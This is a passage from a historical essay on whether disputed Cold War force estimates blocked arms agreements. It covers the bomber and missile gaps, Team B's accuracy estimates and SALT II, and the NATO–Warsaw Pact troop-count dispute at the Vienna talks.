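Analysts first estimated what the Soviet Union could build, and their readers mistook this for a forecast of what it would build. The Arms Control Association points out that the public comparison added to the confusion by setting the missiles the Soviets might have against those the United States actually planned. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates now addressed what Moscow would probably do. This was an improvement, but the change looked suspicious in an election year. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, suggested that the administration had doctored the intelligence to balance the budget.

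Garthoff adds that analysts thought it prudent to lean towards the worst case. An underestimate might lead to defeat in war, but they believed an overestimate would only lead the United States to build more weapons than it needed. They rarely considered that the Soviets might respond to what the United States built because of these estimates.

Institutional interests also played some part. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles and produced the highest forecasts of Soviet forces, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, produced lower ones. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the CIA's estimates, defended the Air Force officers' honesty in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986). He said that a man who had spent his career in the Strategic Air Command thought it sensible for a big country to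 have a large intercontinental force, and expected the Soviets to think so too. I doubt that self-interest and sincere belief are competing explanations, since people who choose a career in bombers are likely to think bombers are important. But interest cannot fully explain the high forecasts, because the State Department's intelligence office did not buy missiles and its forecasts were nearly as high as the Air Force's.

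Khrushchev encouraged the error by exaggerating Soviet missile production. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper accepted the claim as fact. He also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he said this, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power.

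Photographs could have exposed the bluff, but the U-2 covered too little of the Soviet Union. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, from around the start of 1960, concedes that an exhaustive search had not identified one operational launch site outside the test range. Its inference that the Soviets were mass-producing missiles rested mainly on the time since the first tests and on how well the tests had gone. That spring an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range.

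The Army and Navy took this absence of evidence to mean that there were probably no missiles in the field, while the Air Force thought the missiles were in places nobody had photographed. Two CIA analysts made the best argument available at the time against a large Soviet force. They estimated from American experience that 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, and it was hard to believe that so large an effort could have left no trace.

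### How satellites settled the count

In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory from space, and in December another photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Better pictures from June and July 1961 showed two missile complexes. Other evidence also cast doubt on the missile gap. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. Analysts also learned that the Soviets were testing a second generation of ICBMs. The first generation was huge and used a fuel that could not remain in the missile for long, so Moscow had good reason to build only a few and wait for something better.

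The photographs were more persuasive than the spy because analysts could use them to rule out large areas. Stoertz explained that launch sites in the field turned out to look much like those at the test range, so if analysts searched an area and found none, they could conclude with some confidence that it contained no ICBMs. On 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, reported the new figure in the *Washington Post*.

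The Air Force dissented from the September estimate's view of future deployment, and for some time its intelligence officers maintained that a launcher could look like anything and that the Soviets might have hidden hundreds. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, took the news more lightly, describing himself on a secret White House recording as a "patriotic and misguided man" who had helped to spread the myth.

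### Was there an agreement to block?

The most promising negotiation of the period was in a United Nations subcommittee, where the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and Canada discussed general disarmament. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted much of a British and French plan, including ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. In September the United States placed a reservation on all its earlier proposals, and the chance for an agreement passed.

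The political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, agrees that the two sides were close on the main terms that May. But he concludes from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. In game theory terms, the negotiation was *Deadlock* rather than a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual restraint to an arms race but each is tempted to cheat, so better information about the other side may help them. In Deadlock, at least one player prefers the arms race, so better information about the other side's bombers will not produce a treaty unless it changes that preference.

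Fear of Soviet bombers may have had some influence on the preference, since the Bisons caused alarm that same year. But the forecast of 700 heavy bombers came ten months after the Soviet offer, and Evangelista stresses domestic political coalitions and pressures for arming, which do not depend on a miscount of bombers.

While senators and newspapers argued about bombers, diplomats were discussing a treaty that would have limited troops. American estimates of Soviet troops had their own errors. In January 1960 Khrushchev declared that he had 3,624,000 men under arms, when the American estimate was 4,325,000. Western analysts later generally accepted his figure, yet Garthoff notes that the manpower errors of the 1950s never became a public or policy issue. The proposed treaty would have set a common ceiling, which would have been the same on either count.

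The subcommittee's talks collapsed in September 1957, a month before Sputnik and three months before the estimate that started the missile gap, so the gap cannot have caused their failure. It was at its height in November 1958, when ten countries sent experts to Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western delegations wanted a technical study of how to observe the weapons needed for such an attack. The Soviet side also wanted to discuss political measures, including troop reductions in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference broke up in December without an agreed agenda. A dispute about how many missiles the Soviets had could hardly have blocked a limit on missiles there, because nobody had proposed one that the two sides could discuss.

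Washington and Moscow still managed to cooperate on nuclear testing in these years. Both stopped their tests in late 1958, and the pause lasted until 1961. They could do this without agreeing on who had more missiles. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classifies the moratorium as a partial success that later failed.

A formal test ban is the agreement that the missile gap is most likely to have prevented, though only indirectly. The pressure to find Soviet launch sites led to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960, whose targets included Plesetsk. The Soviets shot the plane down and captured the pilot, and two weeks later Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris where the leaders had planned to discuss the ban. But the two sides had not yet agreed how many inspections to allow or how long to suspend small underground tests, so they might well have failed to agree on a ban anyway.

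Neither gap can be shown to have prevented a specific agreement. The delay after the 1961 correction is further evidence that the false count was not the main obstacle. If it had been, limits on missiles should have become much easier to agree on once Washington knew it was ahead, but the first came in 1972.

The gap may have deterred the administration from seeking limits it might otherwise have wanted. Symington, Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Henry Jackson all aired the Air Force's warnings in the Senate, which would have had to approve a treaty. No treaty limiting bombers or missiles reached the Senate in these years, so we don't know how these senators would have voted.

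### What Khrushchev had to hide

Another version of the argument is that the Soviets refused agreements in order to prolong the dispute over the balance, which was useful to Moscow. On this view, an agreement needed inspection, and Khrushchev could not allow inspection because it would reveal how weak the Soviet Union was.

President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. If he had accepted, American planes could have counted Soviet Bison bombers that year, which would have prevented the mistaken belief in a bomber gap.

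There is good evidence that Khrushchev wanted to conceal his military weakness. The historian Tim Naftali, citing Soviet leadership records that Russia has since opened, said at the JFK Library that Khrushchev concluded in late 1959 that he was spending too much on the military. He invested in missiles that would take years to develop, began cutting his conventional forces and bluffed in the meantime. He feared that the Americans would take advantage if they knew how weak he was. He may have known how well the bluff was working, because an American army officer with access to the national intelligence estimates was spying for Moscow. This is close to the situation that Baliga and Sjöström model, in which a weak state is safer if its rival remains in doubt about its strength.

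The evidence fits the years after 1957 better than it fits Open Skies. In July 1955 Khrushchev had no ICBMs to lie about, and he was not yet in sole charge. Soviet secrecy was also much older than his missile claims. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird describe how Stalin closed most of the country to foreigners after the Second World War. The transparency–security trade-off also applied whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak, since photographs would show American bomber crews where to aim.

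Moscow was open to some kinds of inspection. Its plan of May 1955 included control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields. In November 1956 it offered to consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. Measured from the border between the two German states, that zone would have ended in the east near the Soviet frontier. The offer would have opened East Germany and Poland, where the Soviet army was strong, to photography, but left out nearly all the Soviet bomber bases and future missile sites. One would expect such an offer from a leader who wanted to hide either weakness or targets.

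In October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced publicly that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. Inspectors could no longer embarrass Khrushchev by revealing how few missiles he had, yet the Soviet Union continued to resist intrusive inspection. The wish to hide a low count probably strengthened the Soviet refusal during the missile gap, but it cannot have been the only cause, and the claim that Khrushchev "could not" accept inspection is too strong.

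Evangelista mentions that Soviet officials who favoured agreements often had to argue at home that the country was strong enough to accept them, because admitting weakness would have helped their opponents. This makes Soviet statements even harder to interpret, since a boast about missiles could come from someone who wanted to negotiate. Some Western analysts took such arguments as a sign of real confidence.

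### A freeze when both sides knew the score

On 21 January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their offensive and defensive strategic nuclear weapons. By then neither government had much doubt about who was ahead. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBM launchers, while the United States had several hundred more and was building towards 1,054.

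Moscow rejected the proposal, complaining that it offered inspection without disarmament. Even if the two governments agreed on the balance, Moscow had clear reason to refuse a treaty, because a freeze would have kept it permanently behind when it had the means to catch up. Soviet launchers rose from their 1965 level to about 570 within two years and to around 1,450 by 1971.

The missile gap may have contributed to this failure by helping to create the American lead. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 prompted the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. If Washington had known the truth in 1957, it might have built fewer missiles, and a freeze in 1964 might have required smaller concessions from Moscow. But the Kennedy and Johnson administrations settled on the final total of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the bulk of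 the American force, after the satellites had shown that there was no gap. The false forecast therefore helps explain the start of the build-up much more than its eventual size.

In the following years American officials underestimated Soviet forces instead. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the popular belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race by itself. He compared 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the Secretary of Defense's annual reports, with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972. The middle of the predicted range was too high in only two cases, and even the top of the range reached the true number in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged two-thirds of the real figure. For missiles that the Soviets had not yet begun to install at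 the time of the prediction, the real increase averaged three times the predicted one.

Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had led officials to underestimate the Soviet missile force. They also tended to assume that the Soviets shared the common American view that a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* supports his main point, acknowledging that the national estimates of the 1960s missed how much Moscow would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

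He also notes that during the original missile gap, American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe, and that by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. The Soviet Union was building many missiles, but most could not reach the United States.

These figures disprove the claim that American officials always overestimated. They are weaker evidence that officials generally underestimated, because the series begins just after the missile gap ended and covers only one Soviet build-up. Eleven low forecasts of the same ICBM force may be one misjudgement that officials repeated each year. Wohlstetter said that officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes correctly.

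Wohlstetter's article found that American estimates were very accurate for missile launchers whose construction had already begun, on average 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine missiles. This is a minor point in the article but its most important finding for arms limitation. The large errors concerned launchers that the Soviets had not yet started. Satellites had given Washington a count good enough for a freeze, but they could not show what Moscow would later decide to build, and the dispute shifted to what the Soviets would do next. Complaints like Wohlstetter's helped persuade the CIA in 1976 to let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate.

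## The window of vulnerability and the SALT II treaty

By the mid-1970s American satellites could count Soviet missile launchers reliably, and hardly anyone in Washington disputed the totals. People argued instead about how good the missiles were. Those who warned of a "window of vulnerability" expected that by the early 1980s Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to destroy most American land-based missiles, and that new American missiles could not restore the balance until a few years later.

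The warning became a leading argument against SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 18 June 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it. The window of vulnerability is a better test than the missile gap of whether a dispute over who is ahead can block an agreement, because this time there was a finished treaty.

### From accuracy to a forecast

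The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 older Titans in silos, underground shafts that could withstand all but a very close nuclear explosion. The missiles seemed safe in the 1960s. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), an attacker then needed at least one missile per silo, and since some would fail or miss, it would use more missiles than it destroyed.

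This changed when one missile could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a typical claim of the late 1970s, that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of the American force by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400 missiles. Aiming two warheads at each of 1,054 silos would take 2,108 warheads, or about 210 of the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, which could carry ten.

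The 90 percent depends on accuracy. Analysts measure it by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. The power of the warhead and the hardness of the silo together give a lethal radius R, the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, a working warhead destroys the silo with probability

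p = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, p is 50 percent, as the definition requires. If each warhead works with probability r, and two warheads aimed at the same silo do not interfere with each other, the chance that they destroy it is

P = 1 − (1 − r × p)²

For a one-megaton warhead and a silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, the Congressional Budget Office put p at less than 50 percent for a CEP of 1,200 feet and almost 90 percent for 600 feet. A lethal radius of about 325 metres fits both estimates, since the formula then gives 42 and 89 percent. The table uses that radius and Podvig's assumption that 85 percent of warheads work. It compares a CEP of 400 metres, roughly what improved Soviet missiles achieved in tests, with 250 metres, roughly what American intelligence believed.

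| | CEP of 400 metres | CEP of 250 metres |
|---|---|---|
| One working warhead destroys the silo | 37% | 69% |
| One warhead, allowing for failures | 31% | 59% |
| Two warheads, allowing for failures | 53% | 83% |
| Silos left out of 1,000 | About 470 | About 170 |

A 150-metre difference in accuracy, after a flight of more than 8,000 kilometres, determines whether the United States keeps almost half of its silos or about a sixth. The warhead's yield matters less because the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP therefore helps an attacker as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

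The assumption that the two warheads don't interfere with each other favors the attacker, because the first explosion may destroy the second warhead, an effect analysts call fratricide. If only one warhead can explode at each silo, and the second is used only if the first fails, the numbers of survivors in the table rise to about 640 and 325.

The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that nobody could test much of this. Treaties banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, so no one knew exactly how much a silo could withstand. Each side also tested its missiles over its own range, where gravity differs slightly from that along the Arctic route. Assuming a CEP of 1,200 feet, the office expected 45 percent of American land-based missiles to survive, but thought the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. In any case, about half of America's warheads were on submarines,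 and the Soviets had no good way to find the submarines at sea.

### Team B and the estimate of accuracy

In 1974 American intelligence agencies agreed that the first Soviet missiles with independently aimed warheads had a CEP no better than about 470 metres. They thought the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might reach 280 metres. On these figures the Soviets would not seriously threaten the silos until the middle or late 1980s.

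The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress and asked for a rival assessment from the same data. William Colby, the director of the CIA, put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Team B, which produced the rival assessment, consisted of three panels. Two dealt with technical questions, including missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet intentions. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), rejected the view that Moscow wanted only to deter an attack.

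After the exercise, the national estimates generally put the CEP of the first-generation missiles at about 400 metres instead of 470. By the calculation above, this lowers the number of surviving silos from about 580 to about 470, so the strike would still be far from disarming. Podvig regards the revision as minor in itself. It became important because the Soviets began testing improved versions of their missiles in October 1977. American intelligence apparently mistook these for the next generation, arriving years early, and credited them with a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. By 1981, the national estimate was that two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force, and could destroy about 90 percent by the mid-1980s.

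Team B therefore contributed to the alarm, but the agencies' own misreading of the 1977 tests had a larger effect on the numbers.

The exercise was controversial from the start, partly because details leaked to the press. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) approved of outside reviews in principle and called the technical panels constructive. But it found that the members of Pipes's panel all came from one side of the debate, which made the outcome "predetermined". The agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with eminent outsiders. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

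### What Soviet records showed

The committee deliberately did not judge whose estimates were right, and it could hardly have done so at the time. Podvig could later judge them because the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Soviet Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry, had reached an archive at Stanford. They contain test results, missile numbers and figures for the strength of the silos.

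| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First with independently aimed warheads, from 1974 | 470 metres, later 400 | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Next generation, from 1988 | 280 metres, expected in the early 1980s | 220 metres |

The original estimate of 470 metres thus overstated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles, and the revision that followed Team B overstated it further. The Senate committee had praised the technical panels, but at least on accuracy the agencies had been closer to the truth than the panels.

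American analysts also overestimated how much pressure Soviet silos could withstand, which mattered because critics compared what each side would have left after an attack. American estimates were 5,000 pounds per square inch and sometimes 15,000 or more. The strongest silos in Kataev's papers could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent of the silos could withstand no more than 150. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union could have expected about 300 of its land-based missiles to survive an American first strike in 1979, far fewer than Washington believed.

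Podvig concludes that the window never existed, and that the Soviet force did not reach the capability American intelligence had reported a decade earlier until 1991, and then only barely. The calculation has weaknesses, because it relies heavily on one official's papers and Podvig had to convert the Soviet measure of accuracy, the maximum error, into a CEP. The test flights were also shorter than a flight to the United States, but correcting for this would presumably make the missiles less accurate. Podvig's simple model gives the same results as the American estimates when it uses American figures for accuracy and yield, so the disagreement comes from the inputs, for which the Soviet records are a much better source.

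Team B's defenders mostly relied on other arguments. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that for ten years the official estimates had predicted a smaller Soviet build-up than took place, and that no one could judge their quality without asking whether they were correct. He exempted short-range forecasts of launcher numbers, "which can hardly help but be correct." Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics for a panel whose job was to explain past mistakes. He said a similar exercise in 1962 would have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap.

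Pipes (1986) argued in *Team B* that American scientists had assumed their Soviet counterparts also saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence, even though Soviet military journals discussed how to win a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the Team B panel's report, maintains that some of the faults the panel identified still affect American intelligence, including a habit of assessing each weapons programme in isolation.

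Some of this is fair. Wohlstetter's figures confirm that American officials repeatedly underestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, and it made sense to ask why. Wallop was also right that one must compare an estimate with the facts, but on missile accuracy the facts count against Team B. The evidence on intentions is less conclusive. Soviet generals may have wanted to win a nuclear war even if they lacked the missiles to do it. But Podvig shows that Moscow put much more effort into helping its missiles survive an attack than into making them accurate, and that in 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved their accuracy. A government intent on destroying American silos would probably have continued the project.

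### Equal ceilings and unequal missiles

SALT I, the interim agreement of 1972, left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States. When Congress approved it, Senator Henry Jackson secured an amendment asking the President to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. In 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side.

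SALT II kept this formula. According to Christman's *The Selling of SALT*, the overall ceiling would fall to 2,250 by 1981. Within it, each side could have at most 1,200 missiles with independently aimed warheads, of which no more than 820 could be land-based. Such a treaty needed no agreement on who was ahead, and the two governments also exchanged agreed figures for their launchers. On paper, the treaty met Jackson's demand for equality.

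Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate SALT I, did not think the result was equal. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes his objections. The ceiling of 820 was the same for both sides, but the United States would have only 550 such missiles on land before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. The Soviets could also keep about 300 very large missiles, while the United States had none of comparable size. Nitze wanted the treaty to limit *throw-weight*, the total load that a side's missiles can carry. The common ceiling avoided a dispute about the number of missiles, but there was still a dispute about whether to compare the two sides by missiles or by throw-weight.

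The negotiators had little chance of limiting accuracy directly. Christman, an army officer who had worked on the National Security Council staff, explains that satellites could not observe the gyroscopes, computers and warhead-release mechanisms that determine accuracy. The United States was also ahead in accuracy, so a freeze would have preserved its lead, which the Soviets would not accept. Each side therefore had reason to reject a treaty that preserved the other's advantage, even if the estimates were correct.

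### Nitze's campaign and the Senate

Nitze's case against SALT II rested on a scenario in which the Soviets destroyed most of America's land-based missiles but spared its cities. The President could then give in, or retaliate against Soviet cities from submarines, knowing that the Soviets had enough missiles left to destroy American cities. Nitze did not think such an attack was likely, but he feared that Soviet leaders who believed it possible would take more risks elsewhere because they would expect the Americans to back down in a crisis.

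Nitze pressed this case through the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials, and in letters to senators who might decide the vote. In September 1979 he told Senator Frank Church that a Soviet first strike would destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles, half its bombers and 35 percent of its submarine missiles. He said that two senior military men considered these estimates consistent with secret studies of the war plans. Members of Congress could not see those plans, so they could not check his claim.

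Many of Nitze's opponents agreed that the silos were under threat but did not accept the conclusions he drew from this. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, found the scenarios "highly implausible" but agreed that Minuteman would not remain secure for long. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, thought estimates of casualties were too uncertain for Nitze to rely on them as heavily as he did. Christman believed that the Soviets could already threaten a substantial part of the Minuteman force, but still wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty without amendment.

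The disagreement over SALT II was largely about what the treaty would change. In June 1979 Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, asked Nitze whether it was not useful to limit each SS-18 to ten warheads. Nitze replied that the Soviets would probably not add more before 1985 anyway. Podvig has since found that the Soviets considered a version of the missile with as many as 38 warheads, though they may have dropped it because it was impractical.

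Nitze thought America was behind and losing ground, which would normally be a reason to want limits. He opposed the SALT II limits because he believed more spending could reverse the trend and a treaty would make Congress less willing to pay for it. A lower estimate of Soviet accuracy would have weakened his argument considerably, but he would still have objected to the large Soviet missiles, whose existence nobody disputed.

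Other objections had even less to do with accuracy. At a Senate hearing on 11 July 1979, William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, testified that both countries had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972 and that SALT II would let them add many more. Moynihan's *The SALT Process* (1979) describes how this dismayed supporters of arms control. When Carter announced in September that the United States would build 200 large mobile MX missiles, partly to solve the problem of vulnerable silos, the Federation of American Scientists called the decision an "arms-control disaster". Because the government responded to the window of vulnerability with a new missile, the window also hurt the treaty's standing on the left.

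Senators also worried about verification, because the United States had just lost listening posts in Iran that monitored Soviet missile tests. They remembered that under SALT I the Soviets had replaced a medium-sized missile with the much larger SS-19. The agreement did not forbid this, but American negotiators had hoped to prevent it.

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Carter administration withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration. The invasion was the immediate cause and would have made ratification very difficult whatever senators believed about Soviet missiles. The estimate probably helped make the treaty vulnerable to such a shock by strengthening the opposition beforehand. Because the Senate never voted, it is impossible to say whether the estimate changed enough votes to defeat the treaty in a calmer year.

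Both governments still broadly kept to the limits for years. The United States did so until the treaty would have expired, including under Ronald Reagan, who had quoted Nitze in his 1980 campaign. By Kataev's figures, the Soviet Union had 778 land-based missiles with independently aimed warheads in 1985, below the ceiling of 820. Podvig thinks that costs and industrial habits may have limited the Soviet programme more than the treaty did, so this is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. Still, it suggests that leaders could tolerate the limits while disagreeing about the balance. The dispute was a greater obstacle to getting the two-thirds Senate vote needed for ratification than to observing the treaty's terms.

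### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to decide what to do about land-based missiles. Its members and advisers included Brown, who had defended SALT II, and several supporters of a larger build-up. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) reported in April that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all 1,047 remaining American silos with only part of their force. It accepted the central estimate behind the window of vulnerability and stated it more strongly than the 1981 intelligence estimate had.

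The commission disagreed with those who considered the silos on their own. If the Soviets timed their attack so that warheads hit the silos and the bomber bases simultaneously, they would have to launch their land-based missiles first, which would give the American bombers time to take off. If they instead fired all their missiles at once, those from nearby submarines would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the others reached the silos. The United States could launch its land-based missiles in that interval, when nuclear explosions on its own soil had already confirmed the attack. American submarines at sea would survive in either case.

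The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, which Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy. For the longer term it proposed a small missile with a single warhead, which would be a less attractive target. It also criticised limits on launchers, which satellites could count easily, because such limits encouraged both sides to build large missiles with many warheads.

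Reagan endorsed the recommendations on 19 April, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. *The Politics of Saving the MX* describes the report as mainly an attempt at a political compromise on the missile, after earlier panels had failed to find a technical solution. The report's point about timing was sound whether or not it was politically convenient. The commission made the claim of vulnerability much less urgent but did not correct the estimate of Soviet accuracy. According to Podvig, American intelligence did not revise its figure for the SS-19 from about 220 metres to about 390 until 1985.

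## When the counts or the units differ: troops, cruisers and warheads

The SALT II negotiators agreed on how many launchers each side had, even though they disagreed about what a missile was worth. At the Vienna talks on forces in Central Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had there. For years NATO refused to sign anything until they agreed on a number, so Vienna is where we would most expect to find a disputed baseline blocking an agreement by itself.

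### Counting soldiers in Vienna

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions opened on 30 October 1973 and covered troops in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side, and in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. Neither alliance came mainly to reduce its troops. Brady (1981) explains in *Negotiating European Security* that the Nixon administration wanted an argument against senators who were pressing to bring American soldiers home, since it made little sense to withdraw them unilaterally if Moscow might offer concessions in return. Moscow wanted the West to attend a separate conference on European security and agreed to the troop talks in exchange.

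NATO proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. The Pact said that the two sides were already equal and proposed that both make cuts of about 17 percent, in three stages. It even objected to the word "balanced" in the name of the talks. *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe* (Lellouche and Paolini, 1989) explains that the Pact objected because the word implied equal ceilings.

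In November 1973 NATO presented figures of 925,000 ground troops for the Pact and 777,000 for itself. The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel, 987,300 in all, as of 1 January that year. NATO replied in December that the Pact had had over 150,000 more ground troops on that date than it had declared. The two counts of the Pact's air forces differed by only 17,700.

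The table shows how each formula would have affected the ground forces. The cuts for the common ceiling come from Brady, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| | NATO | Pact, by its own count | Pact, by NATO's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | About 791,000 | 805,000 | More than 960,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | About 91,000 | 105,000 | More than 260,000 |
| Troops left after a 17% cut instead | About 657,000 | About 668,000 | About 797,000 or more |

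A common ceiling required similar cuts from the two alliances by the Pact's count, but by NATO's count the Pact had to remove almost three soldiers for each one NATO removed. The percentage cut would have left the alliances nearly level by the Pact's count, but would have left the Pact about 140,000 soldiers ahead by NATO's.

NATO's own total was open to argument too. France boycotted the talks and refused to let its troops in West Germany, about 58,000 of them, be counted as NATO forces. NATO had 742,000 ground troops in 1975 without the French and 800,000 with them, according to figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body.

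In June 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000, on condition that the West accept its figures. This raised the same difficulty as the common ceiling of 90 missiles in the earlier example. The Pact could have withdrawn 105,000 soldiers and declared it had reached the limit, while NATO's analysts would have believed it still had at least 855,000.

### Who counts as a soldier

Brady thinks the gap may have come from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone who wore an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did a job that normally belongs to ground forces, whatever uniform they wore. In Poland and Czechoslovakia, for example, many of those who operated anti-aircraft missiles belonged to a separate air defence command, but NATO counted them as army personnel because they wore army uniforms.

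American intelligence had already calculated how much difference this example made. *Revised CIA/DIA Estimates of Warsaw Pact Manpower in the NATO Guidelines Area* (1973), a joint paper by the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, counted 927,000 Pact ground troops by uniform. When the analysts moved air defence personnel into a separate category, the total fell to 886,000. That difference of 41,000 is only about a quarter of the later dispute, so if counting rules explain the rest, the two sides must also have disagreed about how to count other groups.

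The CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) counted all uniformed servicemen on active duty except those in the navy. Its total of 992,000 ground troops included students at military schools, construction units, and soldiers assigned to officers' clubs, shops, sports teams and bands. The analysts warned that they might have counted some people twice and included some civilians. For several years they had also assumed that Soviet divisions gained men when they gained new units. They then found that some had not, and cut their estimate by 11,800 soldiers.

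Ordinary error could also explain part of the gap. In 1973 the two agencies judged their total for Soviet forces to be within 10 percent of the truth and their overall totals within 15 percent. If the margins for ground troops alone were 10 percent for Soviet forces and 15 percent for the East European armies, the lowest figure consistent with the estimate was about 811,000. That is close to what the Pact declared three years later, although NATO's estimate had risen by then. The agencies' figure for the Pact's air forces was even less reliable, and rose from 112,000 to 202,000 in the same revision.

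The Pact may instead have concealed some of its troops. It had waited more than two years to give any figures, and it refused to break them down by division, although NATO thought a breakdown would show where the difference lay. By 1978 the two sides had established that the gap was largest for the Soviet and Polish forces. The Pact objected that NATO was using the dispute to extract information about the structure of the Pact's armies. That fear was reasonable whether or not the figures were honest, since a list of divisions and their strengths is useful to anyone planning to fight them.

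A later document shows that Pact leaders at least considered the consequences of publishing false numbers. RRCHNM's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, telling his colleagues that the data they were about to publish must be exact. He said the West already knew their strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, and would accuse them of lying if they declared less. "We can no longer hide anything," he added. This suggests that concealment had once been possible, but it does not prove that the 1976 figures were false. American analysts also revised their own estimates considerably, which suggests that Western intelligence was less precise than Yazov claimed.

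### NATO sets the data aside

In December 1979 NATO suggested a small first step, in which the United States would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. The two sides would need to agree only on the number of American and Soviet troops, and could leave counting the Polish, Czechoslovak and East German troops for later. In July 1980 the Pact proposed withdrawals of 13,000 and 20,000 instead, pointing out that the Soviet Union was already withdrawing 20,000 men from East Germany on its own. That November it offered a three-year freeze on the total forces of each alliance, based on the figures already presented. NATO would not accept a freeze without agreed data. The dispute over numbers was plainly an obstacle at this stage, but the two sides had not agreed on inspections either.

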